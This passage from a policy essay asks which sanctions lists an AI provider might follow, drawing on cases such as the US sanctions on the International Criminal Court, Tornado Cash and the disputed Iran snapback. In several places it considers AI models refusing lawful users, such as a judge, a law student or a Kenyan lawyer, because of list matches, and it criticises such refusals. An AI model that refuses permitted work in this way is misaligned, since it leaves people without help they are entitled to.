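**One authority lists the party and the others ignore it.** China has not listed Hezbollah, but it does not require anyone to serve Hezbollah either, so a provider that follows the SDN List breaks no Chinese rule. A missing name is also weak evidence of innocence. A government may never have considered the party, may lack the staff to prepare the case, or may want to keep its list short. At the UN, one committee member's objection may have blocked the listing.

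**The authorities agree, but at different times.** Ahmed al-Sharaa, the Syrian President whom resolution 2799 delisted, had been on the American list since May 2013 and on the UN's since that July. His forces overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and he took office the next month. In May 2025 President Trump met him in Riyadh, and OFAC licensed dealings with his government and with him personally. His name nevertheless stayed on both lists until November, when the Security Council removed it on the 6th and the United States and Britain did the same a day later.

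For about six months, a provider that only matched names would have refused to provide al-Sharaa's office with services that OFAC had expressly allowed. A model relying on its training could have kept refusing after November.

Such delays are common. For Iran-related names, the median gap between an American listing and the matching EU or British one ranges from about 200 to more than 400 days. CSIS also found that agreement is high in the year of a crisis, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but halves by the second year, as the United States keeps adding names that its partners do not adopt.

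Other lists also sometimes keep names that the UN has removed. Niederberger and Biersteker found at least 103 parties that the UN had delisted and the United States still sanctioned in December 2021. Of these, 94 were among the 251 removals from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. They found two such cases in the EU, one of them Osama bin Laden, and none in the UK. Some of the American cases may be late paperwork, but others may be real disagreements, since the Ombudsperson's recommendation can remove a name from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list even if the United States objects.

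A single state can also reverse a listing within months. The United States listed Alexandre de Moraes, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court, in July 2025 and, according to PolicyRisk, removed him on 12 December. The rows for the Criminal Court judge and Lockheed Martin could change just as fast.

**Sometimes one state lists a party that others protect.** The EU has publicly defended the International Criminal Court's judges against American sanctions, and a treaty binds its member states to cooperate with the Court. China's measure against Lockheed Martin is meant to punish the American government, which the company supplies. European governments maintain measures to soften the effect of American sanctions on Cuba. A provider that refuses to serve such a party pleases one government but acts against another's declared policy, and sometimes its law. Waiting helped with al-Sharaa because one side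 was late to update its list, but it doesn't help when governments disagree about policy.

### Why agreement among allies is weaker evidence

The number of lists that carry a name is a poor measure of how strong the case against that person is. OpenSanctions' *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021) reports that twelve sources then listed Han Se Pak, the head of KOMID, but only five listed Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The Security Council had listed Pak in 2017, under the name Pak Han Se, and every UN member then had to act on that decision. Most of the twelve listings probably repeat it. Prigozhin was a Russian citizen close to the Kremlin, and Russia could block any UN listing. The difference between the two counts mostly reflects the obligation of states to apply UN listings.

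Allies copy one another's listings without being obliged to, share intelligence, and coordinate their announcements. In 2022 several G7 governments listed hundreds of the same Russians within days of one another, and CSIS recommends that Washington package its designations so that partners can adopt them quickly. If three governments rely on the same file and it is wrong, all three listings are wrong, so they count as three pieces of evidence only if each government checked the facts for itself.

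After leaving the EU, Britain copied the EU's existing sanctions programmes into its own law (Bernatskyi, 2024, *Un(packing) Sanctions Data*). So some of the roughly 1,800 people on both the British and EU lists are there because Britain inherited EU decisions it had taken part in as a member.

*Identifying the Hierarchical Influence Structure Behind Smart Sanctions Using Network Analysis* (2019) examined who lists targets first, using about 1,700 lists issued by 85 institutions since 2001. For each pair of lists, the study counted the targets that appeared on one before the other. A high count suggests that one authority follows another, although two governments reacting separately to the same bombing would produce the same pattern.

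A developer can learn more from disagreement between allies than from their agreement. The United States' allies have access to much of its evidence and usually share its aims, so when they adopt almost none of its Cuba listings, they probably object to the policy rather than lack information.

Agreement between rivals is stronger evidence because they have separate intelligence services and different allies to protect. On a UN committee, the United States, Russia and China can each block a listing that rests on a weak case against someone they want to protect. When none of them does, governments with a motive to find faults in the case have at least had the chance to challenge it.

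That argument fails when no member has such a motive. Few governments will use their influence to defend a small militant group that no state backs, and a member may let a rival's proposal pass in return for help elsewhere. ETIM is the doubtful case among the three parties on all four lists. China wanted the group listed in 2002, when Washington was seeking Chinese cooperation against terrorism, and critics have long suspected a bargain.

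In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), an American federal appeals court examined some of the evidence about ETIM when it reviewed the detention at Guantánamo of a Uyghur whom the US government linked to the group. The government argued that its claims about ETIM were reliable because they appeared in several documents. The judges replied that repeating a claim does not make it true. They could not tell where the information in the documents came from, and found it credible that some of it came from a single source, the Chinese government.

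## Do unilateral lists carry one state's foreign policy into an AI?

The laws behind unilateral lists give foreign policy as a ground for sanctions. IEEPA, the statute behind most of the SDN List, lets the President act against foreign threats to the "national security, foreign policy, or economy" of the United States. Britain's 2018 sanctions act lets ministers use sanctions to further the government's foreign policy objectives. The EU adopts its autonomous listings under its Common Foreign and Security Policy. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law exists to protect the country's sovereignty, security and development interests.

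An AI company that refuses everyone on a unilateral sanctions list applies one government's foreign policy to users in Nairobi or São Paulo, who have no vote in it. The government that picks the names is often a party to the dispute, so it is judging its own case. A widely used AI could also extend the list's effects further than a bank does. A bank that applies the US SDN List closes an account, but a model trained to follow the list might refuse to summarise a listed judge's ruling for a law student, and it would do so in every country where people use it.

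### Objections at the United Nations

Most governments object to unilateral sanctions in principle. The UN General Assembly regularly adopts resolutions against them, usually calling them "unilateral coercive measures". In June 2025 it voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to declare 4 December an international day against such measures. The United States and most European states voted against.

The votes on the American embargo against Cuba are more lopsided. In 2023 and 2024, 187 states called for an end to it, and only the United States and Israel voted no. In October 2025, after Washington had lobbied other governments, the vote narrowed to 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions. Most EU members supported the Cuba resolution even though they defend unilateral sanctions in general, partly because American measures against Cuba also threaten European companies.

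These resolutions are recommendations, and governments have mixed motives for supporting them; some are under sanctions themselves. China and Russia back the resolutions but keep their own lists, which they describe as countermeasures. The votes are good evidence that most states have not consented to the United States or the European Union choosing targets for them, but they are weak evidence of whether any particular person belongs on a list.

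The UN Human Rights Council created a Special Rapporteur on unilateral sanctions in 2014, on a proposal that Iran presented for the Non-Aligned Movement. Alena Douhan, a Belarusian professor of international law, took up the post in 2020. She accepts a unilateral sanction as lawful if it breaks none of the sanctioning state's obligations, or if international law excuses it as a proper response to another state's breach, but she thinks few actual sanctions meet either condition.

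In her 2022 report to the General Assembly, on sanctions in the "cyberworld", she argued that people in sanctioned countries lose access to software, online platforms and payment services, and that this harms their education, work and access to information. Her critics point out that China and Russia have helped to fund her work, and that she relies heavily on what the sanctioned governments tell her. Her reports also mostly collect examples, rather than measure how many people lose a service because of the law and how many because a company is cautious. The recent American sanctions on the International Criminal Court provide better-documented examples.

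### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Nearly two-thirds of UN members have joined it, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). The United States and Israel have not, and both reject the Court's claim to jurisdiction over crimes on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. The Court has used this claim to authorise an investigation in Afghanistan that included American forces, and to issue arrest warrants for Israeli leaders over the war in Gaza.

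In 2020, the first Trump administration put Fatou Bensouda, the previous prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, on its sanctions list (Laucci, 2025, *US Sanctions Against the ICC*). President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which declares a national emergency over the Court's efforts to prosecute "protected persons", meaning Americans and the citizens or lawful residents of allied countries that have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) put the order into effect and repeat its finding of a threat to American national security and foreign policy.

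The listings came in stages. The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* and JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* give most of the dates:

| Date | Added to the SDN List | Washington's reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the prosecutor | Arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister |
| June 2025 | Four judges | Rulings on Afghanistan or on the Israeli warrants |
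| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert | Her statements and her dealings with the Court |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | The Afghanistan ruling; support for the Israeli warrants |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights organisations | Helping the Court pursue Israelis |
| December 2025 | Two judges | Votes to reject an Israeli appeal |
| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the Court's president, and a trial lawyer | Direct part in cases against people whose governments reject the Court |
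| 9 October 2026 | The Court itself | Its claim to jurisdiction over Americans |

By August 2026, nine of the Court's 18 judges were on the list. One of them, Kimberly Prost of Canada, describes the effects in NPR's *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026). Banks cancelled her credit cards, although they had issued them in the Netherlands and Canada. She lost services from American companies unpredictably, and one evening Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. The French insurer AXA, which covers the Court's staff, has refused to pay her medical claims even though, she says, no law requires it to follow the American list.

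The United States listed Prost for a 2020 decision in which she and four other judges unanimously allowed prosecutors to investigate crimes in Afghanistan. According to The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025), the authorisation covered the Taliban, Afghan forces, American forces and the CIA. Prosecutors never pursued the American part. Prost compares her role to that of a judge who approves a search warrant. In Judicature's *Sanctioned Judge Speaks*, she mentions an earlier "sanctions job" in New York, where she was the first Ombudsperson for the UN's Al-Qaida list.

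Other officials report similar losses. Courthouse News quotes Khan as saying that his ex-wife's bank froze her account after he sent her money for their children. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that the French judge Nicolas Guillou cannot use a Visa or Mastercard, or order anything online through an American intermediary. The people giving these accounts are campaigning against the sanctions, and some are suing over them. But the accounts are specific and consistent, and several involve companies that could easily have contradicted them.

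Newsday reported as fact that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address at the Court. Microsoft contradicted this, saying it had never ceased or suspended its services to the Court, although it acknowledged having been in contact with the Court during the process that led to his disconnection. Both sides therefore accept that Khan lost the account, but they dispute who cut it off and under how much pressure. We cannot conclude from the case that Microsoft acted alone. Because of the case, the Court decided to reduce its dependence on Microsoft, and it has since replaced the company's office software with openDesk, a German product.

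Albanese's listing is the closest to a sanction for speech. She holds an unpaid UN mandate on the Palestinian territories and doesn't work for the Court. Announcing her listing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused her of, among other things, "open contempt for the United States, Israel, and the West", according to The Jerusalem Post. ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) reported that a federal court in Washington ordered the government on 13 May 2026 not to enforce the listing. A provider that had refused to serve her until then would have been following a decision that an American judge considered probably unlawful.

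In December 2025 the administration had demanded an amendment to the Court's founding treaty to protect President Trump and his top officials from investigation, an end to the investigations of Israeli leaders, and the formal closure of the investigation of American troops in Afghanistan, according to L'Orient Today's *US threatens new ICC sanctions unless court pledges not to prosecute Trump*. When the Court did not comply, the United States listed it too. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Rubio said.

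A government has thus sanctioned judges who might try its own officials, a clear example of a state acting as judge in its own cause.

### Would OFAC's licences cover an AI service?

The sanctions on the Court took effect at once, though some news reports describe them as starting in April 2027. The same day, OFAC issued licences that allow much of the Court's business to continue for now. Two of these licences matter to an AI provider.

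General License 13 runs until 7 April 2027. *US Adds International Criminal Court to Sanctions List* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the licence as allowing dealings "ordinarily incident and necessary" to continuing or ending the Court's operations and contracts. If the Court's translators already pay for an American AI service, keeping the subscription seems to qualify as continuing operations. Buying a new AI tool to search evidence is less clearly covered, because the tool might be useful without being "necessary" to existing operations.

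General License 14 has no stated end date. It covers internet communications, enterprise software such as payroll and finance programs, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services. An AI assistant built into one of these programs probably falls under it. It is less clear whether a stand-alone chatbot does, because Cybernews quotes the licence as covering "services incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", and a chatbot produces its own answers rather than carrying messages between people.

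OFAC used similar language for Russia in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Mondaq's *U.S. Issues Telecommunications & Internet Communications General License For Russia* gives examples that include email, videoconferencing, web hosting and "chat", which then meant people typing to one another. A cautious lawyer would ask OFAC before relying on General License 14 for a chatbot.

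Neither licence helps the officials the United States has listed by name. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave companies until 17 September 2026 to wind down their dealings with Akane and the trial lawyer. An American provider could therefore supply an AI tool to the Court but not to half its judges, and would have to check each user before opening an account.

The ban may also cover people who write to the Court. It forbids Americans to provide "funds, goods, or services" to those listed, and in Harvard Law School's *U.S. sanctions against the International Criminal Court* the lawyer Andrew Loewenstein argues that services include submitting evidence or an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Independent advocacy remains legal, according to the National Law Review. Suppose a Kenyan lawyer asks an American chatbot to help draft an amicus brief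 for the Court. The brief would arguably benefit a listed party, but the lawyer is doing nothing wrong under Kenyan law. If the chatbot refuses, American policy has limited the help a Kenyan can get with an argument to a court of which Kenya is a member. A request to summarise one of the Court's judgments doesn't raise this problem, because nothing is sent to the Court.

### What defenders of unilateral lists can answer

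The United States also makes an argument about consent. Its announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, notes that the country never joined the Court and claims that Democrats and Republicans both reject the Court's jurisdiction over Americans. That claim is largely right, but rejecting the Court's jurisdiction over Americans does not imply support for sanctions. In Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?*, Alex Whiting, a former prosecution official at the Court, recalls that the Bush administration at first opposed the Court but in 2005 supported the Security Council's referral of Darfur to it. The Biden administration gave the Court evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine.

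A provider takes a side only if it makes an exception of the Court by refusing to serve it. Serving the Court could be seen as favouring its members' policy over Washington's, but it gives the Court only what any other customer gets.

Many unilateral listings also have little to do with disputes of this kind. In the same week that OFAC listed Khan, it joined Britain and Australia in listing Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to the LockBit ransomware group (ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) reported both listings). In October 2025 it listed the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accused of running online fraud from guarded compounds (Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2025). American prosecutors also charged the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, and in January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and handed him over to China.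 Since two rival powers had reason to pursue him, American foreign policy alone is unlikely to explain the listing.

A provider that discarded the SDN List because of the Court would also lose its warnings about Zservers and the Prince Group. A model can recognise a request for ransomware without any list, but an agent paying a front company's invoice probably can't tell what is behind the company.

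Another argument for unilateral lists is that the Security Council cannot act against a permanent member or those it protects. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution, supported by nine of the fifteen members, that would have sanctioned Syrians and Syrian companies over chemical weapons attacks. The United States and the EU listed people involved in the Syrian weapons programme on their own authority. If AI providers followed only the UN's list, a government with a veto could keep its allies off the list they all used.

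Defenders add that elected governments answer to voters and courts for their lists. The history of the US sanctions on the Court partly supports this. In January 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to sanction the Court, with 45 Democrats in favour, but the bill failed in the Senate. Nine days later the President imposed the sanctions by executive order, using emergency powers that Congress gave presidents in 1977. US courts have since restrained him in Albanese's case. Prost and two other judges sued in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch and three other organisations followed in August. A future president could also lift the sanctions, as Biden did. Americans therefore have some control over the list, but the Kenyan lawyer, whose government belongs to the Court and may have protested, has none.

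### When is a unilateral sanction unlawful?

International lawyers disagree about how far a state may sanction another without the Security Council's authorization. No general rule obliges states to trade with one another or admit one another's citizens, so a state may usually stop doing so as long as it breaks no treaty. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice did not regard the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Critics of unilateral sanctions cite the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which forbids economic coercion aimed at making another state give up its sovereign rights.

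A state injured by another state's breach may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop. It is less clear whether states that were not injured may do the same, as when a European government freezes the Russian state's property because Russia invaded Ukraine. The UN's International Law Commission deliberately left this question open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Douhan takes a narrow view of such measures, while Western governments have acted on a broad one.

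A developer therefore cannot settle the matter by following only "lawful" sanctions. It would have to take a position on questions that the Commission left open, and a lawful measure can still be purely political. For example, a state may lawfully deny a judge a visa because it dislikes her ruling.

### How Ethereum followed one country's list

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, gives some idea of what happens when shared infrastructure adopts a single state's list. No company runs it. Computers around the world take turns adding batches of transactions, called blocks, and whoever adds a block decides what goes into it. In August 2022, OFAC listed the mixing service Tornado Cash, including its Ethereum addresses, which left block producers to decide whether to keep accepting transactions involving those addresses.

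Many block producers stopped including transactions that involved the listed addresses, often without deciding to. Most producers bought ready-made blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays. The largest relay left these transactions out, so a producer anywhere in the world that used only this relay left them out too. According to the tracking site MEV Watch, almost 80 per cent of blocks were passing through such relays by November 2022.

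In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of the blocks they studied to participants who intended to comply with OFAC's sanctions list, and found that the affected transactions waited 85 per cent longer on average. Most of these delays lasted only seconds, because another producer would soon accept the transaction. The share of filtered blocks fell the next year as producers switched to other relays.

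Neither the UN nor the EU had listed Tornado Cash. North Korean hackers used it, and a Dutch court convicted one of its developers in 2024. But lawful users relied on it too. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said he had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing the recipients.

The code-hosting site GitHub went further and took down Tornado Cash's source code. OFAC then explained that its sanctions did not forbid publishing or discussing the code, and GitHub restored it. An AI that refused to explain the same code would have made the same mistake. The filtering had lasted more than two and a half years by the time OFAC delisted Tornado Cash in March 2025, after losing in court.

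Parts of this could also happen with AI services. A few companies supply the models that thousands of other products use, so a refusal trained into one model would reach users whose own provider never chose a list, much as the relay's filter reached producers abroad. The chief difference is that someone refused by a chatbot has to find another one, while an Ethereum user whose transaction one producer ignored only had to wait for the next producer to pick it up.

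### How far the charge holds for each list

The charge that unilateral lists carry one state's foreign policy into an AI holds fully for the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The United States listed judges for rulings about its own citizens and its ally's leaders, and offered to relent if the Court changed its treaty. The charge holds much less for Zservers, where the harm doesn't depend on US foreign policy. The SDN List contains both, and a provider that matches names against it treats them alike.

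Political listings also extend beyond the Court. In August 2026 the State Department listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that provided email and web hosting, as a terrorist organisation, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Italy had not listed it. OFAC's notice, *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License* (2026), gave companies time to wind down their dealings. According to Cybernews, the collective still lost its PayPal account, its domain and its Italian bank account, and closed within days. The accusation may be true, but Italians lost an Italian service because of an American decision that no Italian court had examined.

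American lists also have the widest effect abroad, because foreign companies depend on American banks and technology. AXA's treatment of Prost is an example. Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* reports that the Netherlands has asked the EU to prepare a law against this kind of compliance with American sanctions.

The EU's list is just as much an instrument of foreign policy as a single state's, and people outside Europe have no more say in it. It is harder to accuse the EU of judging its own case, since 27 governments must agree and the EU's courts demand evidence, but these checks do not remove the politics. In December 2025 the EU listed Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel, for spreading what it called pro-Russian propaganda, so it too has sanctioned people for what they say. The EU also says that its sanctions do not bind foreigners acting outside its territory, so a provider that applied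 the list to all its users would extend European policy further than the EU claims to.

The charge that unilateral lists carry one state's foreign policy into an AI holds on nearly every point for China's lists. The department that imposes a countermeasure also judges whether it is justified, no court can overrule it, and China's citizens cannot vote out the government responsible. The damage is limited because many of the measures only ban trade and investment, which gives an AI provider outside China little reason to refuse a company like Lockheed Martin.

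## Is the Security Council's list a neutral alternative?

A provider that doesn't want its AI to follow any one state's foreign policy could use only the Security Council's list, which the governments of Kenya, Brazil and China all have to apply already. The five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a sanctions resolution or block a name in committee, so a name is added only if rival powers all allow it. An AI that based its sanctions refusals on this list alone would not have to side with the United States against China, or with China against the United States.

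The rule has practical advantages too. The list is short, so an AI that follows it will turn away fewer people who only share a name with somebody listed. And all governments have promised to apply the list, so any government that punished a provider for following it would be contradicting its own promise.

The consent behind the list is weak, however. At any time, 178 of the UN's 193 members have no seat on the Council and no vote on its decisions, though when they joined the UN they agreed to obey them.

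### What the veto keeps off the list

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Security Council voted on a resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members supported it, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia blocked this draft even though it contained no sanctions, so it was not going to let the Council freeze the assets of the generals and arms makers involved. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions. In March 2022, 141 states in the General Assembly voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

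The United States, the EU and Britain listed many Russians that year, but the UN listed none. An AI agent that followed only the UN list could therefore open an account for a Russian maker of attack drones, order its motors and pay its shipping agent. The agent might notice the military purpose if the company described it, but could infer little from an invoice for small electric motors.

This is neutral in one sense, because the provider treats the Russian company like any other customer. Ukrainians would probably disagree, since the company's own government kept it off the list. The other permanent members have the same protection and can extend it to allies, as the United States has done for Israel. The list therefore treats the five fairly evenly but favours them over everyone else. Many of its entries concern militant groups, or countries such as Haiti, Libya, Somalia and South Sudan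 that have no veto and no ally willing to use one for them. A Haitian gang leader can be on the list while a Russian general is not, even if the general has killed more people.

A defender of the Council's list can answer that leaving a name off means only that the world's governments have not decided collectively to act, not that they approve of the person. This answer works if a provider has other grounds for refusing dangerous customers, but not if it treats "no match" as clearance, as automated screening usually does.

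### How the sanctions on Iran came back

Since 2025 the permanent members have also disagreed about what the UN list contains. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, with Russia and China voting in favour. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in exchange for relief. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the EU. The Council endorsed it unanimously in resolution 2231, whose text the UN (2015) published with its account of the meeting. The resolution lifted the sanctions but included a way to restore them, known as the "snapback":

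1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
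4. On 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, resolution 2231 expires and the Council closes the Iranian nuclear file. This does not happen if the old sanctions have already returned under step 3.

A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under this procedure it could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief. Russia and China therefore could not block the sanctions' return by voting no.

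Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they wrote that Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. International inspectors could no longer account for several hundred kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The three governments had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for this stockpile and resumed talks with the United States, but said Iran had not taken up the offer.

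South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, while nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. Each draft needed nine votes to pass, so both would have failed even if no Western member had a veto.

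The thirty days ended on the evening of 27 September, New York time. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, took the view that the old sanctions then applied again. It put the Iran committee's website and sanctions list back online, according to the UN's summary of a June 2026 Council meeting.

### Why Russia and China say the sanctions lapsed

Russia had set out its objections before the notification, in a legal note to the UN with two main arguments (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 11 August 2025*).

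One of Russia's objections is that a state must go through the JCPOA's own dispute process before it notifies the Council. That process begins in a joint commission of the participants and can move on to their foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board. The Europeans pointed to a letter of January 2020 in which they had invoked the process, but Polyanskiy replied that the commission never decided to start it.

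The other argument is that a state can't claim rights under an agreement it is breaking. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The Europeans then kept sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023. Russia concludes that they had lost the right to use the snapback.

Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) signed *Letter dated 18 October 2025* for China, Iran and Russia. They hold that the notification was void, and that the sanctions therefore never returned in September and resolution 2231 expired on schedule.

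The wording of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. A participant needs only to "believe" that there is significant non-performance, and the resolution merely "encourages" participants to use the JCPOA's dispute process. But the procedural argument has some support in the JCPOA itself, which called for the complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust that process.

There is also a precedent from 2020, when the United States, having left the deal, tried to trigger the snapback and announced that the UN sanctions were back. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany, and the Secretariat did not restore the list. That case differs because the United States was no longer a participant, while the Europeans never left. No court has settled the matter.

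### The votes of 2026

The dispute returned to the Council in March 2026, when the United States held the presidency and scheduled a briefing on the Iran committee. Russia and China argued that the committee did not exist and forced a vote on whether to hold the meeting. Eleven members voted in favor, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the meeting took place. According to the UN's account, the American representative said that every state should now be freezing the listed parties' assets. The Russian representative said the Western states had lost the right to invoke the snapback through "chronic violations" of the deal.

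On 17 September the Council voted on an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. The result was again eleven in favour and two against, with two abstentions, but this vote was on substance, so the two votes against were vetoes and the draft failed. The experts had never started work. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General had proposed members for the panel and the Council never approved them.

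Each side accuses the other of acting from self-interest. According to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the United States says Russia breached the restored resolutions by buying ballistic missiles from Iran and sending it attack helicopters in January 2026. If so, Russia vetoed an investigation of its own conduct. The United States also has a stake, because it and Israel have been in an armed conflict with Iran since February.

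The Iran committee still handles requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. It received 13 between September 2025 and June 2026 and objected to none of them, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). China and Russia answered each request with a letter saying that they did not recognise the committee. The committee also did not approve a United States proposal to update the list, apparently because China and Russia opposed it.

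As a result, the list is again much as it was before 2016. The UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) lists the 121 restored names. They include Qasem Soleimani, the general killed by an American drone in January 2020, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a nuclear scientist assassinated that November.

### Two answers for one university

Malek Ashtar University trains engineers and does research for Iran's defence ministry. The Council listed it in 2010, and it is among the 121. Suppose it applies for a business subscription to an AI service that refuses anyone on the UN list. The provider should refuse if Britain is right that the university is under an asset freeze, but should treat it as an ordinary customer if China is right that the listing ended on 18 October 2025.

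The same problem arises with payments, because Bank Sepah, one of Iran's largest banks, is also among the restored names. If an agent pays a carpet exporter's invoice into an account there, the payment is ordinary unless one accepts that the bank is back on the list.

A provider could settle such cases in several ways:

| How the provider reads the UN list | Result for the university | Who in effect decides |
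|---|---|---|
| It uses the list on the Secretariat's website | Refuse | UN officials |
| It adopts its own government's reading | Refuse in London, serve in Shanghai | The provider's home state |
| It counts Council members | Refuse | Fifteen governments, ten of which serve for only two years |
| It drops any entry whose legal force a permanent member disputes | Serve | Any one permanent member |
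| It refuses if either reading would require it | Refuse | Whichever side wants the sanctions |

The Secretariat's list is the easiest to use because anyone can download it. Iran objects that the officials who publish it have no authority to settle the question. In a letter quoted by NEI Magazine, it wrote, "The Secretariat is not a decision-making or interpretive body." Iran is right that the UN Charter gives them no such power, but they still have to publish a list that either includes these names or omits them.

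If each provider adopted its own government's reading, a British and a Chinese company could both say they follow the UN and still treat the same university in opposite ways. This may well happen, since companies answer to national authorities. The UN list would then share the weakness of the unilateral ones, because a user's treatment would depend on the provider's nationality.

Counting governments gives a clear result in the Council, but Iran points to a larger group. The Iranian Foreign Ministry cites a declaration that the 121 members of the Non-Aligned Movement adopted in Kampala in October 2025. (The number of restored names is also 121, by coincidence.) The declaration calls for resolution 2231 to end "in accordance with paragraph 8", which contains the ten-year limit. But paragraph 9 suspends that limit if the sanctions have already returned, so a government could accept the declaration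 without taking Iran's side on the snapback. Sierra Leone and Somalia, both members, had voted against continuing the relief only weeks before.

Dropping disputed entries comes closest to the original idea of refusing only those whom all the major powers agree to sanction. But any permanent member could then cancel old sanctions for AI users by announcing that it no longer recognised them. Under the Charter, a permanent member can veto new decisions but cannot withdraw old ones on its own. Refusing on either reading avoids that problem, but it harms Iranians, such as the carpet exporter, who have no say in the dispute.

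For a provider already committed to a UN-only rule, the Secretariat's list is the most defensible choice. It is public, it follows the more natural reading of resolution 2231, and it spares the provider a political judgement about each customer. But the provider would be accepting the Western reading over the Russian and Chinese one, and it chose the UN list to avoid taking sides between states.

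The dispute is about whether the listings still have legal force, not about the facts behind them. Russia and China voted for the resolutions that listed the university and the bank, so rival powers once accepted the case against both. The provider can give that some weight whichever side is right about 2025, though the university's entry is sixteen years old.

### The end of the expert panels

A sanctions list needs updating because listed companies change their names, move their money and set up new firms. The Council relies on panels of experts to track these changes. They are small groups of investigators who trace shipments and payments and report to a sanctions committee. Their reports often identify front companies that a government later proposes for listing.

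The UN panel for North Korea worked for 14 years, until Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. Later that year the United States and ten allies or close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. The team publishes detailed reports, including one on North Korean hackers and workers who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, who could at least dispute a finding before it was published. The new team's reports may be just as accurate, but they do not show that rival powers accept the evidence.

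Iran's case is heading the same way. MacIntosh, the British ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the panel "will no longer operate" but that the sanctions still bind every state, in a speech later published as *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States announced plans in the same debate for an "independent, multilateral panel" outside the Council. Gulf News reports that American diplomats also complain of delayed or refused appointments to the panels for Yemen and the Central African Republic.

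The dispute over Iran has also affected the UN's other lists. Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees as a package. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the Iran committee, and the Western members would not accept one without it. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), no committee therefore had a chair in the first half of 2026, the longest such gap since records began in 1979. Colombia suggested appointing the Iran chair separately. Most members agreed, including the Western ones, but Russia and China were uncomfortable because the plan required the Iran committee to meet. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reports that the deadlock continued into August, when the ten elected members and the five due to join them protested jointly.

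The committees continued some of their work. The Council's president, a post that rotates monthly, took over urgent tasks such as exemption requests and proposals to list new names. Between March and June, seven committees held informal consultations on their experts' reports. But some members apparently wanted to keep the work to a minimum to maintain the pressure to reach an agreement.

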